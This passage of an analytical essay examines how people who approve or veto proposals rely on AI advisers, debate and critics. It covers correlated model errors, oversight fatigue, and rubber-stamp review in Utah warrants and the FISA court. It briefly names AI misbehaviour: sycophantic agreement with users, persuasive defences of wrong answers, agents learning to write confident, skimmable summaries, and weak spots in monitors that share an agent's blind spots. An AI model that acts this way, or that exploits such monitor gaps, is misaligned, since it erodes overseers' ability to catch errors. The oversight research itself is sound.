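| People's accuracy overall | 62.5% to 61.7% | 62.5% to 64.5% |

With help, people corrected about two fifths fewer of the AI's mistakes. This drop is hard to see in the overall scores, and would be harder to see if the AI were more accurate. If Gemini had been right 90% of the time, and the second kind of help had changed people's accuracy by the same amounts on its right and wrong answers, their overall score would have risen by about 9 points. A manager who looked only at that score would conclude that the reviewers had become much more useful, even though they were catching fewer of the errors they were hired to catch.

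In one task, which is close to what a veto holder does, raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the kind of help, though they got better at recognising the safe ones. In the running example, with 97 good proposals and 3 harmful ones, a fall in the catch rate from 89.7% to 81.2% loses about 2.6 points. The help would still be worthwhile if it also saved more than 2.6% of the good proposals from wrongful refusal, or more than 26% if a harmful plan lost 100 points instead of 10.

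People rarely used the choices the AI's help gave them. In the deception-detection task, when the AI's first answer was wrong but one of its other two was right, people who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11% of the time. These people didn't know which answer the AI had ranked first. Dividing the task into parts often left people little to do. On one dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

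Dividing cases by confidence didn't work well either. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the people or the AI, whichever was better. Dividing cases this way requires a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jain's earlier fact-checker did one narrow task and had a confidence score that tracked its accuracy fairly closely.

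Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't show that the help caused the differences. They also tried each kind of help with only one AI model, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

### Explanations, links and citations

Other experiments also found that people follow richer advice more often without getting better at telling when it is wrong. The AI adviser in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) was right on 75% of trials. Changing how much detail and explanation it gave changed how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished its good advice from its bad advice. When people overruled it, they were more than twice as likely to add an error as to remove one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI's two best answers to questions it was unsure about, and these sometimes misled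 people on questions that others had answered correctly without help.

Evidence only helps if people read it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people whether to accept an AI's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research. The documents behind the verdict were one click away, and people rated them the most useful information they had. They consulted the documents less when the AI also explained its verdict, though they went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the sources were links to other websites, and people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

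The most practical test so far concerns American courts. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the other side can ask for a default judgment, and a court has to check the papers before granting it. Only 6% of people sued over debts in Los Angeles respond, so usually nobody argues against the request. Court staff have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted the request. They found that the court should have refused 4% of the requests and awarded less money in another 10%.

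Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the original filing. In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. They made up to 62% fewer errors on requirements that meant searching many pages.

This assistant helped even though it gave verdicts. Each verdict was on a small question, such as whether a signed declaration was in the file, and a reader could check it against a highlighted line in seconds. Worledge and colleagues compared students who had the whole assistant with students who didn't, so we can't tell whether the highlighted passages alone would have helped as much.

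### Debate in front of people

Earlier experiments found that debate helps mostly when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a text that was hidden from the judges, and the judges did better with a debate than with a single consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors with a human consultant arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found gains when the text was hidden, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without this gap in knowledge, AI judges often did no better than when they answered the question themselves. Research on critics has also had mixed results. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds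 bugs in code, did better than individual people in 2024, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people without hiding anything from them. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. Some then chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the people started with a wrong belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

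Debate raised people's share of right answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI consultant, which defended the true statement in half the cases and the false one in the rest, changed the share little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

There were only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The people who read the debate started below that because of how Carro and colleagues had chosen them. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their score would still have risen to 50%, and that rise is more than half of the improvement. About one time in ten, a group of roughly 100 people would score as high as 57.6% by guessing. Two other groups scored 63.0% and 54.3% after reading debates but before discussing them. Together, the three results suggest that debate did more than make people doubt themselves, but the effect above chance is modest.

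Combining judges gave the best result. When Carro and colleagues added up the votes of small groups, weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. They calculated this from existing answers without running a separate experiment. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy further.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were also more likely to be right. Among those who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right, compared with 61.3% of all judges, but only 27.6% of judges were that confident. A veto holder could approve a proposal only when a debate leaves her that sure, and otherwise refuse or ask for more evidence.

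### When the judge is an AI too

A firm may want to save staff time by having a cheaper, weaker AI system judge the debate. Carro and colleagues found that this often fails. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debate and could still be persuaded to abandon a right answer.

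In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used competitive programming problems and visual logic puzzles, which a program can mark. A strong AI proposed a solution and defended it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. In the debate version, a critic also gave its opinion and could agree with the proposer. This design is a fairer comparison than making a consultant defend an answer it would have rejected. It is also closer to a veto holder's position, because the judge sees a finished proposal and decides whether to accept it.

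In three of the five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer's defence. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In these three pairs, the judge caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the wrong solutions with a critic, and wrongly refused about as many right ones as it did without one. Without a critic, the proposer's defence tended to make the judge agree whether or not the solution was right.

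In the other two pairs the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking the solution itself. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The people in Shi and colleagues' study, who corrected fewer errors once they had help, may have done something similar.

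Further rounds of argument added nothing beyond the first critique, so a veto holder can probably get most of the benefit of a debate from one independent critique. Five pairs of models are too few to be sure of this pattern, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that it holds for proposals that a program can't grade.

### What to ask for, and in what order

The veto holder should write down her own view before she asks the adviser anything. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide first reduced their over-reliance on advice. People tend not to like such steps, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), so they will probably skip them if the software allows it. A written first view also lets her count how often she drops it for the adviser's, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. This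 process takes time, so it suits the few proposals she has chosen to examine rather than a stream of routine requests.

Next she should ask the adviser for evidence without a conclusion, such as exact quotations, logs or records that she can see without following a link. For the database, she would ask which programs had used it in the past year and whether a backup exists. She should ask for evidence on both sides, because an adviser that gives no conclusion can still choose only facts that favor one side.

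She can then ask for the most serious objection, worded so that she or someone else can check it. Otherwise she has to take the adviser's word for it. She should also test whether the adviser is better than she is at finding faults in this kind of proposal, by giving it old proposals whose outcomes she already knows and comparing its answers with her own.

The adviser's verdict comes last, and if it contradicts the veto holder's own view, she shouldn't automatically prefer either one. Suppose that, in the running example, she catches 80% of harmful proposals and wrongly objects to 10% of good ones, while the adviser catches 90% and wrongly objects to 1%. If their mistakes are unrelated, a proposal that only she objects to has about a 2.4% chance of being harmful, and one that only the adviser objects to has about a 38% chance. If a harmful proposal loses 10 points, she should refuse any proposal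 with more than a 9% chance of being harmful, so she should approve the first and refuse the second. If a harmful proposal loses 50 points, she should refuse both.

None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, and the best order may differ between a merger and a shell command. She can test the sequence herself on proposals whose results she later learns. If her written first views are right more often than her final decisions, the advice is making her decisions worse and she should change what she asks for.

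## Whether an AI adviser removes the dependence or moves it

A veto holder can count how often her adviser is right only if she learns how the proposals turned out. A director who votes on one merger never does, so she has to decide whether to trust an adviser without any results. She turned to the adviser because she couldn't judge the proposal, and she may be no better at judging the adviser. If she asks a second adviser about the first, she faces the same difficulty.

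### A chain of experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a layperson who believes a claim only because she has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for it. She hasn't done the research, can't assess the expert's evidence and may not understand it. Hardwig thinks her belief is still rational, because people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred.

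A veto holder can check one expert by asking others, as a patient asks one doctor about another. Hardwig says that this only extends and refines her reliance on experts. The chain can be any length, but it has to end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose an AI agent reports that nobody uses an old database, a second system confirms the report, and a third confirms the second's check. If none of them has looked at the log of which programs opened the database, the two confirmations add no evidence to the agent's guess.

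On this account, an adviser can move the veto holder's dependence but can't remove it. Moving it may still help her a great deal, because without an adviser she depends on the proposer, who wants her approval. Hardwig accepts that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or is covering for his colleagues. The veto holder often can't tell whether a proposal is safe, but she may be able to find out whether her adviser would gain from her approval.

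### Evidence about the adviser

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that Hardwig makes this reliance sound blind. A novice who can't assess the experts' evidence can still have evidence about the experts. Goldman lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, appraisals by people who know the field, the experts' interests, and their track records.

Arguments can help a novice who can't follow them in detail. If one expert answers every objection and his rival never does, Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. Goldman gives much less weight to quick and smooth replies, since a good debater can learn to produce them. With AI advisers, the novice should give them no weight, because a language model can answer any objection fluently within seconds, whether or not the answer is right. A specific objection that nobody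 has answered still counts against the claim it challenges.

Appraisals of AI systems often take the form of test scores, which another AI system may have assigned. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which nine models marked other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% to the smaller model's 41% when they answered the questions as multiple choice. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A veto holder should therefore ask whether anyone checked a score against known answers.

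An adviser's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A veto holder can usually learn who sells an AI adviser and whether the same company sells the agent. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to see. Many AI models have learned from people's ratings to agree with the user, so she should ask for advice without revealing which answer she hopes for.

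Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. An AI adviser's record is easier to collect than a person's, since the AI can judge a thousand old cases in an afternoon. The record also applies to other copies of the same version, whereas a good medical school can still produce a poor doctor. But the record may no longer be accurate once the supplier updates the model.

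Testing a model on old cases can also overstate its skill if it saw the outcomes during training. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. He flagged 27% of them as probably leaked because all three models answered correctly with near certainty, though some of these questions may have been easy. Cases from the veto holder's own files, or from after the model's training, are safer tests.

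Using this evidence takes some expertise too, because a novice may not know that outcomes can leak into a test. She can ask somebody who understands testing, even if he knows nothing about mergers. She then depends on him, but she can check his work more easily than she can check a valuation.

### When advisers make the same mistakes

Goldman is wary of judging a claim by how many experts agree with it. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement is no extra evidence that he is right, however many there are. A second expert's agreement is useful only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

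If two AI advisers each miss 10% of flawed proposals and their misses are independent, 1% of flawed proposals get past both. If instead half of each adviser's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss the 5% of flawed proposals that fall in it. Of the remaining 95%, each misses 5 in 95, or about 5.3%. If those misses are independent, both advisers miss 0.95 × 0.053², or about 0.3% of all flawed proposals. In total, about 5.3% of flawed proposals get past both.

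| Share of each adviser's misses from the common blind spot | Missed by both of two advisers | Missed by all of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| A quarter | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Three quarters | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| All | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With a common blind spot, adding a third adviser helps almost not at all. The table also shows how much a second approval should tell her. If each adviser approves 99% of sound proposals, a second approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by about ten when the advisers' misses are independent, but by less than two when half the misses come from the blind spot. If the second adviser is an exact copy of the first, its approval doesn't change the odds.

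A second adviser also adds false alarms. In the running example, an adviser that misses 10% of harmful proposals and wrongly objects to 1% of good ones gets the veto holder about 93.0 points. If she uses two such advisers, whose false alarms are unrelated, and refuses any proposal that either objects to, she gets 94.8 points when their misses are independent. She gets 93.5 when half their misses come from a common blind spot, and that smaller gain may not justify adding the second adviser.

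Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about experts who are not independent doesn't hold in general. For instance, followers might have been good at choosing whom to follow. If hundreds of firms tested several AI models and picked the same one, its popularity is some evidence that it is good. But if their copies of the model agree about a particular merger, that still counts as only one opinion.

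Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are, after subtracting the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The two advisers with the half-shared blind spot match on about 90.5%. That is 8.5 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a score of about 0.47 on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means identical answers. Across 130 models, the average score between models of similar ability from different developers was higher for more accurate models. The tests were multiple choice, and nobody knows what causes the trend.

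Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in a larger set of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem a little, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent people too. It also measures how often two wrong models give the same wrong answer, while a veto holder needs to know how often one adviser misses what another missed.

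Spiro found that forecasting errors by versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while he puts the usual figure for pairs of people at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this correlation comes from scoring every forecast against the same yes-or-no outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any beliefs about the world. These models are also old now, and newer ones might be more or less alike.

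People and AI systems can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts for Claude Code, testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic checker blocked, but only 6 of the roughly 116 (about 5%) that it let through. Some commands are probably hard for any reviewer to recognise as dangerous.

### One supplier for the agent and its checker

Anthropic supplies both Claude Code and the checker that reviews its commands. The developer knows its agent's usual mistakes better than anyone else and can build a checker to catch them. But it also earns more when the agent works without interruption, and an error in its data or training methods could affect both the agent and the checker.

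*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves, for an abstract model, that if a system perceives two inputs as the same, nothing it reports about itself can reveal the difference. Suppose an adviser can't distinguish a command that deletes a file named "~" from one that deletes the user's home directory. It will give the same answer in both cases if asked whether it has overlooked anything. Only a checker that can tell the two commands apart will expose the mistake, and a checker from the same supplier may not be able to. The proof covers only inputs shown separately, so putting both versions side by side might still help.

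*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns of a more direct form of the problem, in which the system that acted also writes the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify its action, so a veto holder who reads all three is still relying on one source.

Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee two independent opinions either. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a link between the models. On the two leaderboards, having the same developer raised agreement by an average of 2 to 7 percentage points, which is small compared with how much models from different companies already agree.

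When many veto holders use the same adviser, their mistakes also happen together. If a thousand boards each use an independent adviser that misses 10% of flaws, about a hundred will miss any given flaw. If they all use one adviser, they will either all catch it or all miss it. The average number of misses is the same, but a market can absorb a hundred bad decisions more easily than a thousand. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that financial firms increasingly rely on shared models, cloud platforms and data sources, and that a British review has recommended an AI-based supervision system that could look for the resulting risks. A supervisor that used the same models as the firms might overlook the same risks.

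### Shareholders who follow proxy advisers

Large investors already depend on advisers in a similar way. A fund may hold shares in thousands of companies, each with proposals to vote on every year, and few of those votes matter enough to justify much research. Most funds buy recommendations from one of two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis. Paul Rose counted 114 institutions whose votes matched one adviser's recommendations more than 99% of the time in 2020. Critics call this robovoting, but some of these institutions may have thought about how to vote, since an adviser can apply a voting policy that the client chose.

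Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen (2016) found better evidence of influence. They compared companies just above and just below a cut-off that ISS used to decide which executive pay plans to examine more closely. A negative recommendation lowered shareholders' support by about 25 percentage points, but this does not show whether the advice improved their votes. In Andrey Malenko and Nadya Malenko's (2019) model, fewer shareholders do their own research when they can buy an adviser's opinion cheaply, and the vote as a whole becomes less informed unless the adviser's information is accurate enough.

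In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at American companies and use its own AI tool instead. If each large investor built its own tool, investors' mistakes might become less alike than they were with two advisers. But if the tools all ran on the same few language models, investors would still share a common adviser, one that is harder to see. An investor that owns its tool can at least test it on past votes and change its instructions, which it couldn't easily do with a proxy adviser such as ISS.

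### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Dependence also becomes harder to escape if people lose the skills they would need to manage without the adviser. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes many steps faster than its users can follow, so they approve steps they don't fully understand. They also do less of the work themselves, so they get less practice at recognising when something is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly observed that operators of highly automated industrial systems were least prepared for the rare emergencies that still needed them.

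Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat a tired user's approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a long plan already under way. Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotating reviewers, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval.

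This is a position paper, and some of the evidence it cites comes from people who used AI to write essays, which is different from approving an agent's actions. There is some direct evidence that working with AI reduces skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors before and after they began using an AI system to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the system, the share of patients in whom they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. Neither study tested people whose only task was to approve or refuse.

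A reviewer may not notice that her skill is declining. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. The study didn't follow them over time, so it can't show whether they were losing skill.

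The argument applies most strongly to people who used to do the work they now approve, such as programmers. A director who could never have valued a company has less skill to lose, though she may get out of the habit of asking questions.

### Two views of where this leads

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people may keep their votes and vetoes while losing the understanding and bargaining power that made them effective. For veto holders, the strongest part of this argument is that every step can be reasonable. If an adviser is right more often than the veto holder, she does better by following it on each proposal. After ten years, she may have no way to tell whether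 its advice still serves her interests, and rivals who stopped checking will have moved faster than she did.

This argument is a projection of where several trends could lead. Spiro looked for an early sign of that outcome by testing whether human forecasters on the website Metaculus shifted towards the models' answers after ChatGPT appeared. He detected no shift beyond what the emerging facts explained, but his study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

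Other writers think that AI advisers could give ordinary people help that only the rich can afford now. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues (2020) argued that AI systems should be loyal to their users, as the law expects of doctors and lawyers, and should disclose any conflicts of interest. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar (2025) called for "agent advocates", which users control, in place of agents that serve the platforms supplying them. On this view, people without an AI adviser would rarely be able to judge independently. Someone who is sued over a debt and can't afford a lawyer depends on the honesty of the company suing her. An adviser that is wrong one time in ten but has no reason to mislead her would be a large improvement.

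That case is convincing for a person who has nobody else to ask. It is weaker over the long run, because a model, unlike a lawyer, has no licence to lose if it betrays a client. The supplier would have to owe the duty of loyalty, and courts would have to enforce it. Both sides could be right about different people. A debtor with one lawsuit may gain from an AI adviser, while a regulator who uses the same adviser for thousands of decisions may become unable to work without it.

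### What makes dependence less dangerous

Dependence does less harm if the veto holder can switch suppliers, so she needs more than one supplier, with advisers that make different mistakes. She can test whether they do by using old proposals with known flaws. Suppose her current adviser misses 20 out of 200, and she gives those 20 to another adviser that also misses about 10% overall. If the second adviser misses about 2, its mistakes are probably independent of the first's. If it misses about 10, it shares about half of them. She should also keep her records somewhere that neither supplier controls, or she will lose the evidence she needs to compare them when she switches.

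The veto holder needs a track record for the adviser that she can retest. A supplier can update a model overnight, so she should keep some test cases private and rerun them after each update. This works well for commands and loan applications, where outcomes arrive quickly. It works badly for mergers, where outcomes take longer, so the advice itself has to be easier to check. Advice that a price is too low still leaves her relying on expert judgment. If the advice instead cites a letter showing that a rival bidder offered more in March, she can read the letter and check the claim without another expert.

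Finally, the adviser should have no stake in approval. That depends on who pays for it, as with auditors, and on how it is trained. A supplier that trains an adviser on customer satisfaction rewards it for endorsing what customers already want to approve. A veto holder could ask her supplier to train it on how proposals turned out instead, though for many proposals nobody will ever know.

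## Telling a working veto from a rubber stamp

A veto holder with good advisers may still approve almost everything, either because her proposers send few bad proposals or because she would approve whatever they sent. The people who rely on her veto often see only her approval rate, and they can't tell from it which explanation is right.

### What an approval rate leaves open

In the running example, 97 of 100 proposals are good and 3 are harmful, so a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Someone who refuses three proposals at random, without reading any, also approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses exactly three proposals, including a share *c* of the harmful ones, scores 64 + 33*c* points. She scores 97 if she refuses the three harmful proposals, about 65 on average if she picks at random, and 64 if she refuses three good ones. She would score 67 by approving everything.

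An approval rate of 100% is just as hard to interpret. The veto holder may approve everything unread, or the proposer may know what she would refuse and never send it, as in the budget example. A change in the rate is also ambiguous. If harmful proposals rise from 3 in 100 to 10 in 100, a perfect reviewer's approval rate falls from 97% to 90%, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that she has become stricter.

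### Three minutes for a search warrant

American police officers often need a judge's warrant to search a home or a phone. The officer submits a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A Utah judge told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that this is a relatively low standard, so a high approval rate is no surprise.

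Utah's online warrant system records, to the second, when a judge opens an application and when she decides. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Of every 100 applications, judges approved 90 on first submission and refused 6, and officers withdrew the other 4. Officers later resubmitted 7 of the 10 that weren't approved at first, and judges approved them. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% in the end. Half of all reviews took about three minutes or less, and one in ten took a minute or less.

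The median approved affidavit has 979 words. An average adult, reading nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, would need just over four minutes to read it. Judges probably read faster, so de Figueiredo and colleagues tried speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute. Many approvals came too quickly for a full reading even at the highest speed. They conclude that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the affidavits they approved.

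Judges who saw early results offered innocent explanations for the quick approvals, and the researchers tested several. Warrants to test a suspected drunk driver's blood are urgent and nearly identical, but excluding them raised the median approval time only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Excluding resubmissions raised it by three seconds, and excluding affidavits that closely resembled others lowered it. The researchers also used a language model to pick out the facts in each affidavit, which cut the median length to 465 words. Many approvals were too quick for the judge to have read even the facts. But an ordinary reader can read 465 words in two minutes, so a judge who took the median time could have read the facts of a typical affidavit if she skipped the rest.

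They also asked whether judges spend longer on longer affidavits. The correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo takes this as a sign of perfunctory reading. The medians for different kinds of crime point the other way:

| Kind of crime | Median length (words) | Median review time | Words per minute |
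|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1 min 58 s | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3 min 22 s | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3 min 17 s | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3 min 49 s | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3 min 25 s | 411 |

The last column is rough because it divides one median by the other, but judges spent more time on the kinds of case with longer affidavits. When de Figueiredo and colleagues controlled for the type of warrant, the judge's background and the time of the review, an extra 600 words added about a minute. The simple correlation may have missed this because review time was measured by how long the file stayed open. The researchers dropped only reviews longer than 60 hours, so files left open overnight stayed in the data, and a few of those can hide a relationship among thousands of short reviews.

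### The judiciary's reply

The Utah Judiciary disputed the study in April 2026. It said it had pointed out problems with the method and inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make the corrections it suggested (KSL NewsRadio, *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). According to the judiciary's own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

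Reviews can average 12 minutes even if the median is three. A judge who spends two minutes on each of nine applications and leaves a tenth open for 102 minutes averages 12 minutes. The study's average was almost 23 minutes, or about nine without the 17 longest reviews. KSL NewsRadio called the three-minute median an average, which makes the two sides seem further apart than they are.

The inaccuracies are harder to assess, because the statement KSL NewsRadio quoted doesn't specify them. Some judges had told the researchers that the software sometimes logged them out mid-review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers found no sign of this but concede it might not show up in their version of the data. The judiciary could help settle the matter by publishing its own median review time.

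### Changes before approval

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the US government may spy on suspected terrorists and other targets. It approves more than 99% of the government's requests. In October 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the requests submitted between July and September. Lawfare notes that the court did not count corrected typos. According to The Japan Times' *U.S. spy court lists changes it forces in surveillance requests* (2013), the figure was meant to answer critics who called the court a rubber stamp. Dianne Feinstein, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, used it for the same purpose in a press release, *FISA Court* (2013), and added that the government withdrew other requests.

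Both figures can be right because the government first sends the court a proposed application, at least seven days before it wants a decision, and can change or withdraw it before filing the final version. According to a Justice Department report, the department counts final applications, while the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts proposed ones. The department's count therefore leaves out any request its lawyers dropped after hearing the court's doubts. Under a 2015 law, the Administrative Office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* gives the number of applications the court granted, modified or denied.

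A reviewer who reads nothing has no changes to ask for, so the 24.4% is better evidence than the 99% of whether the veto works. But Walton (2013) acknowledged that it can be a judgment call whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it. KBIA (2013), a public radio station, noted that the court's legal staff may meet government lawyers two or three times a week, so critics could also accuse the court of working too closely with them. The 24.4% also doesn't distinguish changes that restrain the government by narrowing whom it may watch from changes that add a missing fact, which may only make the same request easier to approve.

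A proposer who expects to make concessions can also ask for more than he wants. If he needs to tap three phones, asks for five, and gives up two after an objection, the record shows a substantive change even though he got all three he needed.

We have to compare drafts to see what a reviewer's objections achieved, but nobody can do this for Utah's warrants. The state's public safety department told the researchers that it deletes applications 21 days after officers submit them, and the courts' office said it doesn't keep those that judges refused or officers withdrew. Officers submitted one application seventeen times, but without the earlier versions, we can't tell whether they fixed what was wrong or found a judge who didn't object.

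### Comparing reviewers

Reviewers who apply the same standard to similar proposals should approve similar shares of them. In Utah, some judges approved nearly every application while others in the same district approved less than 80%. De Figueiredo and colleagues concluded from these gaps and from the refusals that judges as a group are not pure rubber stamps. They suspect that the judges who approved everything may treat review as a formality.

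Some of the differences are due to chance. A judge who refuses 6% of applications in the long run has about a 15% chance of approving 31 in a row, and the comparison includes judges with as few as 31 decisions. Even a real difference doesn't show which judge is right, since the stricter one may be refusing good applications.

The judges may also have received different kinds of applications. Several officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they did this mostly with weak applications, the lenient judges got weaker applications than the strict ones, and the gap in approval rates understates the gap in standards.

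Such tactics make deterrence hard to assess. Suppose officers send fewer weak applications while a strict judge is on duty. If they drop those applications altogether, her veto is working even in a week when she refuses nothing. If they hold them for the next judge's shift, she has only delayed them. A court could prevent this by assigning applications to judges at random, though officers would have to wait if the chosen judge was busy.

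### Reading approvals again

Another test is to check a sample of approved proposals. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen warrants and found several with very thin grounds for probable cause. They then read 40 that judges had approved within a minute, excluding resubmissions and warrants for drunk drivers' blood tests. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid without knocking. The affidavit gave almost 2,700 words of facts, which would take more than four minutes to read at 650 words a minute. Another warrant, approved in 39 seconds, let police seize a rose gold iPhone but did not name its owner.

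These cases show that faults got past judges, but the researchers don't give an error rate, and they couldn't read the refused applications to see which faults judges caught. Still, the second reading makes it harder to defend what the Utah courts told critics in 2019, that there was no evidence judges were violating anyone's constitutional rights (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019).

The study suggests occasional, random audits, in which a second judge reviews everything a colleague decides in an hour, or judges go over some of their past decisions with prosecutors and defence lawyers. The second judge should not know what the first decided, or she may defer to it. Even then, she may share the first judge's blind spots, as two AI advisers can.

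### Later outcomes

Veto holders can sometimes see how approved proposals turned out. After a search, officers file a list of what they took, so a court could calculate how often each judge's warrants produced evidence. A low rate would be a warning, but a high rate wouldn't prove that the judge read the applications carefully. A search can find drugs even when the officer had no good reason to expect them, and a judge who read nothing would still have a high rate if the officers were honest.

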